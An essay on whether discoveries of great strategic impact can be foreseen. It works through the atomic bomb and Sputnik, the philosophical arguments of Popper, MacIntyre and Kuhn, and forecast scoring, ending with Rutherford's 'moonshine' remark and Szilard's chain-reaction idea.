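# Whether discoveries of great strategic impact can be anticipated, and what past scientific races show

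## What does it mean to anticipate a discovery?

The strategic impact of a discovery or technology is its effect on the military, political or economic power of states relative to one another. A few have changed the balance of power. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938, and in August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with fission bombs. The long-range rocket that put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957 was also a weapon that could reach another continent. Historians, intelligence analysts and forecasters have long disputed whether anyone can foresee a discovery with a large strategic impact, and how much of it they can foresee.

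Both events look like plain surprises at first. American Heritage's *Atomic Aftermath* quotes a Shanghai editorialist who still felt "dazed" four days after Hiroshima, and within days of Sputnik American newspapers were accusing their intelligence services of having missed it. Yet some people had expected each of these things for years. H. G. Wells put "atomic bombs" into a novel in 1914. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), an engineering study for the US Army Air Forces, explained how to build a satellite eleven years before Sputnik flew. (RAND was then a research group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company.)

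Modern accounts disagree about whether the public anticipated the atomic bomb. The Conversation's *Atomic plague*, which follows British press coverage in August 1945, calls the weapon "unheard of and unimagined" outside a tiny elite. The Conversation's *Even before Hiroshima, people knew the atomic bomb* argues that the public had held a clear and fairly accurate picture of atomic bombs for decades, drawn from Wells, pulp magazines and popular lectures on radium. Given all that fiction, "unimagined" can't be right as it stands. But each account is partly right, because readers who knew what an atomic bomb would be had no idea that anyone was about to drop one.

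An anticipation is a stated, dated expectation that somebody held before the event. It must also be about something in particular, and most arguments about who foresaw what go wrong on this point.

### Five forecasts that people run together

Someone who expects a discovery may be making any of five forecasts: that it is possible, that it will come by a particular route, that it will come by a particular date, that a particular person or country will get there first, or that it will matter a great deal. A person can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

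According to the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), scientists before 1939 thought it possible in theory to release the energy of the atom but knew no practical way to do it. Engineers, by contrast, knew early how a satellite could reach orbit. RAND's team worked out in 1946 that no single-stage rocket burning the fuels they considered could reach orbital speed, but that a rocket in several stages, each dropping away once empty, could.

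Dates are harder, partly because so many of them are conditional. RAND's engineers thought a satellite would take about five years from a decision to build one. Washington made no such decision in 1946, so the absence of a satellite in 1951 doesn't count against them, but they didn't predict the 1957 launch either. People who anticipate everything else about a discovery can also get its date wrong. *What Happened* relates that Japanese officers were shocked when they worked out what had probably hit Hiroshima, because most of them thought American bomb research was still at the stage of "scientific investigation".

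A predicted date is useful only if it is clear which event it refers to. The historian Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon* that Americans who guessed after 1945 when the Soviet Union would "have the bomb" could have meant a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile, or an aircraft able to deliver a bomb to Chicago, even though these milestones lie years apart.

The usual guess about who would be first was wrong in both cases. Many scientists who joined the American bomb project feared that Germany was ahead, but Germany never built a bomb. Before Sputnik, according to a government review of world opinion that NASA has republished, people widely believed that the Soviet Union was far from challenging the American lead in science and technology.

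Impact differs from the other parts of a forecast because a forecaster can get its size right while getting its nature wrong or not specifying it. RAND's engineers expected a satellite to have repercussions "comparable to the explosion of the atomic bomb", but admitted that they could see the uses of spaceships no more clearly than the Wright brothers could have seen fleets of bombers. Nine months later one of the engineers, Jimmy Lipp, asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" in the United States if another nation turned out to have put up a satellite first. RAND now displays that sentence with some justifiable pride, but Lipp forecast only the impact of such a launch and did not say that another nation would do it.

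The five are not wholly independent. Predicting a date assumes that the discovery is possible, and the date is close to a guess if the forecaster has no route in mind. A rough way to test an old prediction is therefore to look at what the forecaster thought the steps were.

### Whose expectation?

"People were surprised" is also incomplete because specialists, governments and the public know different things at different times. Specialists usually know first. Governments may or may not learn from them, and the public may not take in facts that are already in print. Begley notes in *The Real Sputnik Story* that American newspapers reported regularly on the Soviet satellite programme, but a survey six months before the launch found that half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite.

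Gallup found that only about half of the people it asked were surprised by Sputnik, although many of them had known nothing about it beforehand. The figure comes from International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), the minutes of a meeting at which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polling on Sputnik. People with no expectations may not be surprised by a satellite, so the absence of surprise is poor evidence of foresight. The polls also qualify the familiar picture of a stunned nation. An informal government analysis from October 1957, now in a NASA collection, describes near-hysteria in the United States, but Michael thought that any trauma had occurred in Washington. His view seems better founded because it rests on several separate polls.

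People within the same government can also differ in what they anticipate. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept President Eisenhower and a few senior members of Congress informed about the Soviet satellite effort, while most of Congress heard nothing. An outraged congressman and a calm president could therefore both be honest about what they had expected. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, which had an interest in the conclusion, but it quotes the documents.

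### Discoveries, inventions and programmes

The word "discovery" covers at least three kinds of achievement. A discovery in the strict sense is a new fact about nature, such as that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. An invention is a device or method that uses facts, such as a design for a bomb. An engineering programme spends money, labour and time turning existing facts and designs into something that works.

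The bomb needed all three. *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* traces it to a chain of discoveries that began with radioactivity around 1900, and describes the research as world-wide until 1939. Sputnik needed no new fact about nature. The laws of orbital motion were more than two centuries old, and RAND's engineers said that their design relied only on "sound engineering development". The difference matters to a forecaster because an engineer can list the parts of a programme and estimate how long each will take, but nobody can do this for a fact that is still unknown.

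An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. Atoms of the same element all have the same number of protons but can have different numbers of neutrons. These variants are the element's isotopes. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than 1% is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb can use.

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Each fission releases roughly fifty million times as much energy as burning one atom of carbon. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If two neutrons from each fission each cause another, the number of fissions doubles at every step. After about eighty doublings, it exceeds the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, the whole sequence takes around a millionth of a second.

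Whether the chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many neutrons escape. Neutrons arise throughout a lump of metal but leave only through its surface, so a smaller share escapes from a bigger lump, which has less surface for its volume (doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four). The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. It depends on the material, its shape and density, and whatever surrounds it. The critical mass had great strategic importance because it determined whether a bomb would fit in an aircraft.

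Someone could know all of this and still not know how to get the material. The two isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a factory has to separate them by their difference in mass, which is just over 1%. The other route uses a reactor, which holds a chain reaction steady. Uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also fissions and which chemists can separate because it is a different element. The first reactor started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. By then, most of the remaining work was in industry and design.

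One equation gives the speed the rocket must reach. An object moving sideways fast enough falls towards the Earth as quickly as the Earth's surface curves away, so it never lands. For an object of mass m at speed v, near the surface of a planet of radius R with gravity g, this happens when mv²/R = mg. The mass cancels, leaving v = √(gR), which RAND's engineers put at about 17,600 miles per hour, or 7.9 kilometres per second, for the Earth.

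A missile follows the same kind of path at a slightly lower speed. A ballistic trajectory is an orbit whose lowest point lies inside the Earth (Weeden, 2009). Without air resistance, a missile would need about 7.2 kilometres per second, or nine tenths of orbital speed, to hit a target a quarter of the way round the globe. A rocket that can put a load into orbit can therefore send the same load, or a heavier one, to another continent. An R-7, the largest ballistic missile of its day, launched Sputnik (*Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, Scientific American, 2007).

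Sputnik showed that the Soviets could build a rocket fast enough to deliver a nuclear warhead, but not that they had a working nuclear missile. The satellite weighed about 180 pounds and only had to stay in orbit and transmit a beep. A nuclear warhead of the 1950s weighed far more, and it had to survive the heat of re-entry and land near its target. Senator Richard Russell, quoted in NASA's history of the period, nonetheless declared that the Soviets now had such a missile "beyond a doubt".

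### Races and warnings

A forecast of who will be first assumes that there is a race. In a state race, governments fund rival efforts to reach a capability that they already know or believe to be possible. The winner usually keeps the details secret, so the loser still has to do most of the work. In a priority race, scientists compete to be the first to find and publish a result, which the losers can then use immediately.

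The contestants may not agree that they are in a race. In May 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, called the first satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Five days after Sputnik, Eisenhower told reporters that the American programme had never been a race with other nations. A forecaster who assumed that both governments were trying equally hard would have been wrong even with a sound knowledge of rocketry.

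Intelligence officers distinguish two kinds of warning about a rival's activity. Strategic warning is knowledge that an event is in preparation and is likely within some period. Tactical warning is knowledge of the particular day or occasion. Ryan and Keeley credit the CIA with strategic warning of Sputnik. In March 1957 the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could orbit a satellite that year, but gave no launch date. They made this judgement in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment for the president and senior officials. A CIA review in 1958 was stricter, noting that the agencies had said the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 but had not predicted that they would.

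Warning in this sense depends on observable preparations, such as a launch site, a test flight or a factory. People may discover a new fact about nature without any such preparations, because they often don't know beforehand that they are about to find it.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives ten different events a 10% chance each, and one of them happens. Although she called that event unlikely, her forecasts were accurate as a set, because the events she called 10% likely happened 10% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration.

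A common way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Zero is perfect, and lower is better. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance and one happens, that event adds (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 to her total, and each of the other nine adds 0.1² = 0.01. The total is 0.90, so her score is 0.09. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who said "never" every time would score 0.10, barely worse than she did, so when events are rare, a forecaster can easily appear skilled by always saying they won't happen.

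A good forecast needs more than calibration. Our forecaster could have reached 10% from the base rate alone, which is how often such things have happened in comparable past cases. A better-informed rival who gave 60% to the event that happened and 4% to each of the others would score under 0.02.

We can learn much less from a single outcome. Even if all ten events had a 10% chance, independently of one another, the chance of exactly one happening would be only 39%. There would be a 35% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Suppose a cautious forecaster gave one event a 10% chance, a bolder one gave it 30%, and it happened. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the bolder one by three to one, because the outcome was three times as likely on the bolder forecast. That is some evidence against the cautious forecaster, but not enough to discredit them. If they had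 said one in a thousand, the ratio would be three hundred to one, and a single miss would be enough.

Few forecasts from the 1940s and 1950s can be treated this way, because most forecasters gave ranges or used words like "could" and "probably" instead of numerical probabilities. On 5 July 1957, thirteen weeks before the first Soviet satellite went up, CIA director Allen Dulles wrote to the Pentagon that his analysts did not think they had enough evidence for "a probability statement" on when the launch might happen.

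## Can a discovery be predicted before it is made?

Dulles's analysts thought they lacked the evidence to put a probability on a Soviet launch date. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that no amount of evidence would let anyone predict a scientific discovery, because the idea of predicting one contradicts itself. If they are right, there is little point in asking who should have foreseen fission.

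### Popper's argument

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, published the best-known argument of this kind in the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws from which a scholar can work out its next stages. Marxism was his main example. As the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper thought that his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method, and claimed in the preface to have since refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". His argument runs as follows:

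1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.

It is hard to dispute that knowledge influences history. A historian in 1930 who knew everything about European politics but nothing of fission could not have forecast the diplomacy of the 1950s. But Popper's conclusion is stronger than his premises allow. They show only that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on the details of what people will discover. Other parts may still be predictable, just as a casino owner can predict her annual takings quite well, even though they depend heavily on spins of the roulette wheel that she can't predict individually.

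Popper accepted a limit of this kind, saying that his argument didn't rule out economists predicting what would happen under stated conditions. An essay in Mises Wire mentions a related objection in defense of Marx, that he wasn't a historicist in Popper's sense if he described tendencies rather than inevitable stages.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason was that we can't know today what we will first learn tomorrow. Suppose a physicist predicts today, in full, a result she will first reach next year. She must already have the result to state it in full, and she must have grounds for it to predict it scientifically. She has therefore reached it today, which contradicts the assumption that she will first reach it next year. Popper also claimed to have a more formal proof that no predictor, human or mechanical,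 can calculate its own future results in advance, and he extended this to societies of predictors.

This argument seems right, but it concerns only a predictor's own future results, and a strategist usually wants to predict somebody else's. By the end of August 1945 American physicists knew that a plutonium bomb worked and how to build one, so they could predict in some detail what Soviet physicists would find if they tried the same thing. Popper extends the argument to whole societies, but even then it applies only to things that nobody anywhere has found. The contradiction also arises only if the prediction contains the whole result.

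### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting the example to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, and then realises that he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention or discovery that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to include the concept.

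He wrote "radically" because people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. Anyone who already has the ideas of a bird and a machine can combine them, he says, so the concept of a flying machine is new but not radically new. This concedes a lot, because most of the weapons and vehicles that have mattered to strategists seem to be combinations that somebody could describe in advance. Wells combined a bomb with the energy of radium, and RAND's engineers combined a rocket with a moon. Even the wheel may not be radically new, since it is roughly a slice of log on a stick, and people in the Stone Age had both. The facts of nature that would make some of these weapons and vehicles work, such as the splitting of uranium, were much harder to describe in advance.

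A forecaster can predict what an invention will do even if it depends on a radically new concept. A man in the Stone Age could predict that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that then took six. He would be predicting the effect of the wheel without inventing it. This forecast is less informative than a prediction of the wheel itself, because it would also come true if somebody tamed an ox. But governments often need to know only the effect. A general who has to defend a city needs to know whether one aircraft will be able to destroy it, but doesn't need to understand the physics of uranium.

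MacIntyre's main aim was to undermine managers and officials who claim that social science lets them predict the results of their policies. He counted radical innovation as only one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. He had already argued, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that social events lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this, arguing that if MacIntyre were correct there could never be any social science. This consequence would not have troubled MacIntyre much, because he thought the attempt to build a social science was bound to fail.

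Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the argument but thought it didn't need unpredictability as a premise. On his view, many human events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of what they are doing help make the events what they are. This matters for forecasts of who will be first, because whether two governments are racing, unlike whether uranium splits, depends partly on interpretation. Eisenhower, for example, denied that there had been a race.

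MacIntyre also pointed to economists' poor forecasting record, citing work by Smyth and Ash on forecasts for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Since 1967, forecasts based on sophisticated theory had done worse than simple rules, such as assuming that growth would match its average over the previous ten years. This reflects badly on the theories, but it doesn't help to show that prediction is impossible, because simple rules that used no theory did better. MacIntyre's own position was more moderate than his example of the wheel suggests. Following Machiavelli, he held that better knowledge can limit the power of chance in human affairs but never abolish it, and someone who forecasts in probabilities can agree.

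### Fermat's Last Theorem

Someone who doesn't know the solution to a known mathematical problem can still predict that mathematicians will solve it, just as a newspaper editor who knows none of the answers to tomorrow's crossword can predict that most of her regular solvers will finish it. Participants in an online forum argued about whether such predictions are useful when the problem is very hard. They were discussing longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. One critic objected that discoveries will shape the far future and that nobody can foresee a discovery, even approximately.

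The critic's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was close to giving up on the repair when he suddenly saw how to make it. The critic argued that nobody alive knew more about the problem, yet even Wiles didn't know he was about to succeed. We can calculate the risk in Russian roulette because we know how many chambers the gun has, but before a discovery we don't know how much is missing. The critic concluded that any forecast of human affairs that depends on future discoveries is prophecy, even if the forecaster gives it a probability.

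One participant replied that Wiles only had to decide whether the problem still deserved his time, not estimate a probability, and he did carry on. Another pointed out that things people consider unlikely often happen, as they should if the probabilities are accurate.

The point about unlikely events is stronger. We remember that morning because the proof came. To know whether despair is a poor predictor of failure, we would also have to count the times mathematicians despaired and were right, and there have presumably been many more of those.

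Specialists also had more evidence than the critic acknowledged. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Most experts thought the conjecture out of reach, but it was now the only missing step in a known route to the theorem, so anyone estimating the chance of a proof had reason to raise their estimate.

Another participant offered counterexamples, including Dmitri Mendeleev, who predicted undiscovered elements from gaps in his periodic table. The critic answered that the periodic pattern was the real discovery and that the elements merely conformed to it. The critic gave a similar answer about the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons, arguing that he already knew the relevant discoveries and that most of what remained was engineering. The other participant objected, with some justification, that the critic was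 changing the definition of a discovery to exclude the counterexamples. If nothing that people predict successfully counts as a discovery, it is trivially true that nobody predicts discoveries. Still, the critic was right that it is much easier to see what follows from a discovery than to foresee the discovery itself.

Someone then proposed a bet on whether a commercially viable fusion power plant would be operating by 2030, at 100 to 1 for either side, and asked whether the critic would be neutral between the two. The critic agreed to bet but said that preferring one side was only a feeling, unrelated to the state of the science. This position is hard to hold consistently. Someone with no view should be indifferent whatever the date, which amounts to giving each date a 50% chance. But a person who gives 50% to a plant by 2030 and 50% to a plant by 2100 must also believe there is no chance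 that the first one will arrive between those dates. How accurate long-range forecasts are is an empirical matter. If people write down such feelings as probabilities on many questions, we can score them.

Probability also lets a forecaster account for a result she doesn't yet know. Suppose she gives an experiment a 30% chance of success next year. If it succeeds, she will put the chance of a working device within ten years at 80%, and if it fails, at 10%. Her forecast today should be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. She can plan with 31% now and revise it when the result comes in.

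She can't include an experiment nobody has thought of, and the critic's argument was stronger on this point. An unknown route would make the device more likely than she thinks, and an unknown obstacle would make it less likely. If she reserves some probability for "something else", she can base the figure only on how often earlier lists left out what happened, and comparable lists are hard to find. One participant thought this strengthened the case for longtermism, because if some future discoveries will be dangerous and nobody can tell which, people have more reason to prepare for a wide range of them.

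### Discoveries that theory predicts

In his 1962 article "The Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery", the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn drew a clearer distinction between discoveries that scientists expected on the basis of accepted theory and those they did not. The neutrino, radio waves and the missing elements of the periodic table were predicted, while oxygen, X-rays and the electron were not. Duerr and Holmes Mills (2023) explain in *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery* that scientists know what a predicted thing is before anyone observes it, but observe an unpredicted thing first and work out afterwards what it is.

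MacIntyre's argument fails for particles such as the neutrino, even if describing a wheel amounts to inventing one. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the neutrino in 1930 because energy seemed to go missing in a form of radioactive decay, and experimenters detected it in 1956. Pauli's description didn't amount to a discovery, because he could have been wrong about whether the particle existed.

The discovery of oxygen would have been harder to forecast. Joseph Priestley isolated the gas in 1774, but thought it was air without phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning things released. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas, though he still thought it contained a fluid of heat. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn argued that it is arbitrary to give such a discovery an exact date or a single discoverer. Duerr and Holmes Mills think he exaggerated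 a practical difficulty for historians. Even so, a bet made in 1770 on who would discover oxygen would have been hard to settle.

According to *The discovery of archaea*, which applies Kuhn's ideas to biology, unpredicted discoveries are common in that field. They begin with an anomaly that several scientists may encounter but only a few pursue. A forecaster who couldn't have predicted the anomaly can still notice it and ask what might follow. This was possible with fission, after chemists in Berlin found barium where they had expected elements close to uranium.

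Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, used the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024 to test Kuhn's division of discoveries into predicted and unpredicted. Of the 71 achievements in the prize citations, 33 were discoveries of new kinds of thing or new properties. He classed 19 of these as unpredicted and 14 as predicted. The median time from prediction to observation was 38 years for the predicted discoveries. The unpredicted ones were explained a median of one year after they were observed, although superconductivity took 46 years.

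Theory told physicists what to look for but gave them little idea of when they would find it. The timing depended largely on instruments. The Higgs boson, for example, needed an enormous accelerator. The short median for unpredicted discoveries suggests that outsiders often have little time between the first odd result and a good understanding of it.

The split between 19 unpredicted discoveries and 14 predicted ones depends on how Schindler sorted the cases. He counted the first evidence for quarks, the background radiation left over from the early universe and the first known planet around another sun as unpredicted because the relevant theory, though it already existed, hadn't guided the observers. Counting those three as predicted would change the split to 16 unpredicted and 17 predicted. These cases also show that a well-read outsider could sometimes have anticipated a discovery that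 surprised the people who made it.

The figures can't show how often predictions from theory come true, because they cover only prizewinning discoveries and so leave out failed predictions. The predicted discoveries were still important. The Nobel documents described half of them as revolutionary, compared with about three quarters of the unpredicted ones, though these descriptions refer to scientific importance rather than strategic impact.

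### Which forecasts the argument rules out

The impossibility argument weakens the forecast of the route more than it weakens the other four forecasts. If the route to a capability includes a discovery that nobody has made, nobody can describe the whole route, although a forecaster may be able to describe the steps before and after the discovery. RAND's engineers avoided this problem because their satellite required no new fact about nature.

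The argument rules out forecasting a thing's possibility only when nobody can yet describe either its structure or its effects. In 1839 nobody could have asked whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction. People could have forecast without contradiction that a single bomb might one day destroy a city, but they would have been guessing, because they had almost no grounds for the forecast.

A forecaster can give a probability that a discovery will be made in each decade, although the argument rules out calculating an exact date when the calculation depends on an unknown result. Schindler's 38-year median is a reason to give a wide range of dates. A forecaster can also name the first achiever without contradiction, at least when the goal is known and outsiders can compare the contestants' money, staff and equipment. If nobody has predicted the discovery, the contestants don't know what they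 are competing to find, and a forecaster can only favour the best-equipped laboratories.

Popper's conclusion about history amounted to a claim about the impact of discoveries, and it was partly right. Some effects of a discovery depend on what people later learn to do with it, which is why RAND's engineers could not list the uses of a satellite. But Lipp could foresee that a foreign satellite would alarm Americans, because he only had to know how they would react, not what else people would discover.

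## Who foresaw nuclear weapons, and how much did they foresee?

The impact of nuclear weapons was also easier to foresee than the route to them. Physicists knew by 1903 roughly how much energy an atom contains. They had no idea how to release it quickly until 1939, and in 1940 most of them still doubted that anyone could build a usable bomb.

### The energy in the atom

In 1902 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, then colleagues at McGill University, proposed that radioactive atoms give off radiation because they are turning into atoms of other elements. *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (Kragh 2012) gives this theory a central place in Rutherford's work. The theory also let them estimate the energy in a gram of radium by multiplying the energy of one atom's breakdown by the number of atoms, assuming that every atom would eventually break down.

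*The Central Role of Energy*, a study of Soddy's thought, credits Rutherford and Soddy with establishing by 1903 that radioactive decay released more than a million times as much energy as any source then known on Earth. Their own paper that year more cautiously calculated that a gram of radium would release at least 100 million calories over its lifetime, and perhaps as many as 10 billion. The modern figure is about 3.6 billion.

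A gram of TNT releases about 1,000 calories. By Rutherford and Soddy's figures, a kilogram of radium therefore held as much energy as 100 to 10,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons. Anyone who read their paper in 1903 could have worked out with simple arithmetic that a bomb using this energy might wreck a city.

Fission turned out to release even more energy. One fission yields about 200 million electronvolts, the unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. One molecule of TNT yields about 10 electronvolts when it explodes, a twenty-millionth as much. The ratio per kilogram is almost the same, because a TNT molecule weighs nearly as much as an atom of uranium-235.

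The longer calculation gives the same answer. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms, and each fission releases 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, for a total of 8.2 × 10¹³ joules. A kilogram of TNT releases 4.2 × 10⁶ joules. Complete fission of one kilogram of uranium-235 therefore releases as much energy as nearly 20,000 tons of TNT, although about a tenth of that energy is released too late, or in a form that escapes too easily, to add to the blast.

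Real bombs fell far short of this because they were heavy and fissioned little material. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four tons, and only about a kilogram of its plutonium fissioned. Still, in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, the forecasting researcher Katja Grace (2015) puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the potency of TNT. She notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT.

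Lord Kelvin, the most famous British physicist of the time, rejected Rutherford's view of atomic energy. *Rutherford's Greatness* describes how Lord Rayleigh asked Kelvin to bet on whether he would change his mind within six months. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (A. F., 1933), a report in *Nature*, Kelvin was ready by 1904 to accept that radium atoms change into others, but in 1907 he again found the evidence unsatisfactory.

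In 1904 Frederick Soddy told an audience of British army engineers that whoever learned to control the release of atomic energy would have a weapon that could destroy the Earth. He exaggerated, but he was right that the impact would be enormous. He had much less support for his forecast that such a weapon was possible. Radium takes about 1,600 years to release half of its energy, and nothing chemists did to it, such as heating or compressing it, changed the rate. Soddy knew the energy was there but could only guess that somebody would find a way to release it faster. He did not predict how or when this would happen, or who would do it first.

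### Wells's atomic bombs

H. G. Wells took the physics in *The World Set Free* (1914) from one of Soddy's popular books, and he dedicated the novel to that book. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. According to his summary in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), scientists in the novel discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry then starts to run on atomic energy, and in 1956 a world war begins in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities. The survivors set up a world government.

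Szilard was struck that Wells had picked the right year for artificial radioactivity. Wells was a few weeks out, since Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934. The near match was almost certainly luck, because he had no series of steps in mind from which to calculate a date. His date for the bombs was eleven years late. He also put industrial atomic power before the weapons, but engineers first generated electricity from a reactor in 1951 (Europhysics News, 2011), six years after Hiroshima.

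Wells was also wrong about how atomic energy would be released. His bombs use no chain reaction. They contain an invented element, Carolinum, which behaves like radium but decays much faster, giving off half its energy in seventeen days. They burn for weeks like small volcanoes and leave the ground around them poisonous. Soddy could tell Wells only how much energy atoms held, and Wells imagined what would happen if it came out faster. This was enough for him to foresee the destruction of cities, but he wrongly predicted that a world government would follow.

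Szilard said that the book impressed him greatly but that he regarded it as fiction. It did not make him wonder whether such things could happen.

### Did Rutherford mean it?

By 1933 Rutherford directed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and was the world's leading nuclear physicist. On 11 September he reviewed the history of atomic transmutation at a British Association meeting in Leicester. People still quote one remark from his talk as a classic blunder by an expert.

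Reporters worded Rutherford's remark differently. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reprints the version in the next day's *Times*. In it, Rutherford says that experimenters might get much more energy out of an atom than the proton striking it supplied, but that on average they couldn't expect to gain energy this way, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". A. F. described such expectations as "the merest moonshine". A cable printed in the New Zealand Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) went further, claiming that experiments had proved these hopes to be moonshine. The cable deserves the least trust because its writer also thought that Rutherford had split the atom into eighty constituents, apparently a muddled reference to the eighty-odd known elements.

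Rutherford clearly used the word, but it is harder to say whether he was making a forecast. Backreaction calls the remark perfectly reasonable in context, because he was discussing the proton beam that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently built at his laboratory. The arithmetic supports this. When a proton split a lithium atom, the reaction released about 17 million electronvolts, more than thirty times the energy of a proton accelerated through half a million volts. But only about one proton in a hundred million split an atom, so the experimenters put in about three million times as much energy as they got out.

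But the last part of the *Times* version covers every transformation of atoms, whatever starts it. The notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* also quote a version from A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, in which Rutherford says that physicists cannot control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent and are "not likely ever to be able to do so". If he said that, he wrongly predicted that commercial atomic energy would be impossible in practice.

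Some historians think Rutherford was hiding his real opinion. According to Backreaction, John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release atomic energy, and belittled the idea in public to delay a dreadful new weapon as long as he could. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* similarly describes him as fearing that somebody would release the energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. This view has some support from Maurice Hankey, then secretary to the British cabinet, who later recalled Rutherford taking him aside to suggest that the government keep an eye on nuclear research because it might matter for defence.

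Jenkin's theory may be partly right, but Rutherford probably really had doubts. *The Power of the Atom* (1923), in the Evening Star, reprinted a *Manchester Guardian* interview in which he expressed them, at a time when the neutron had not been discovered and there was no Nazi government to worry about. His reasoning, as the interviewer reports it, is sensible. Uranium and thorium give off energy spontaneously, but the other elements have reached a stable state and won't. Someone who thinks an outcome unlikely but terrible could easily dismiss it in public and still mention it quietly to an official. Other people could act only on what Rutherford told them, which in public was not to expect it.

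Rutherford had been much better at forecasting the means, which was the neutron. Today in Science History credits him with predicting it twelve years before his colleague James Chadwick found it in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so the positively charged nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. A. F.'s report of the Leicester meeting included a prediction that the neutron would be a very powerful tool for research.

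### Szilard's chain reaction

Szilard, by then a refugee in London, read about the speech in the newspapers. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford could not know what somebody else might invent, which is close to the argument Popper later made. He recalled realizing, as he crossed Southampton Row, that if a neutron could split some element and make it emit two neutrons, a large enough mass of that element would sustain a chain reaction. Richard Rhodes, in *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of his history of the bomb, dates this to Tuesday 12 September 1933. Szilard remembered only that it was around the time of the meeting.

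Rutherford's dismissal helped to provoke the idea that refuted it, the chain reaction. His arithmetic doesn't apply when each reaction supplies the projectiles for the next, because nobody then has to provide a hundred million of them. Europhysics News makes the same point in his defence, saying that his remark was true of a single reaction.

But Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave in this way. His first candidate was beryllium because, according to the published masses, its nucleus was heavier than the pieces it could break into, so breaking it should release energy. But the published mass of helium, one of those pieces, was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Szilard applied for a patent in March 1934 even though he hadn't found a suitable element. The application covered the idea of a critical size and briefly mentioned uranium and thorium as unstable elements. He had read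 Wells and knew what a chain reaction might lead to, so he later assigned the part on chain reactions to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret.

On 17 March 1934, Leo Szilard sent some pages of H. G. Wells to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of the British General Electric Company. In his covering letter, he wrote that "all this is moonshine", but that writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics better than scientists (General Electric Company, 1934). He said the physicists had conclusive arguments that nobody could create new sources of energy at present, but he thought they might be missing the point.

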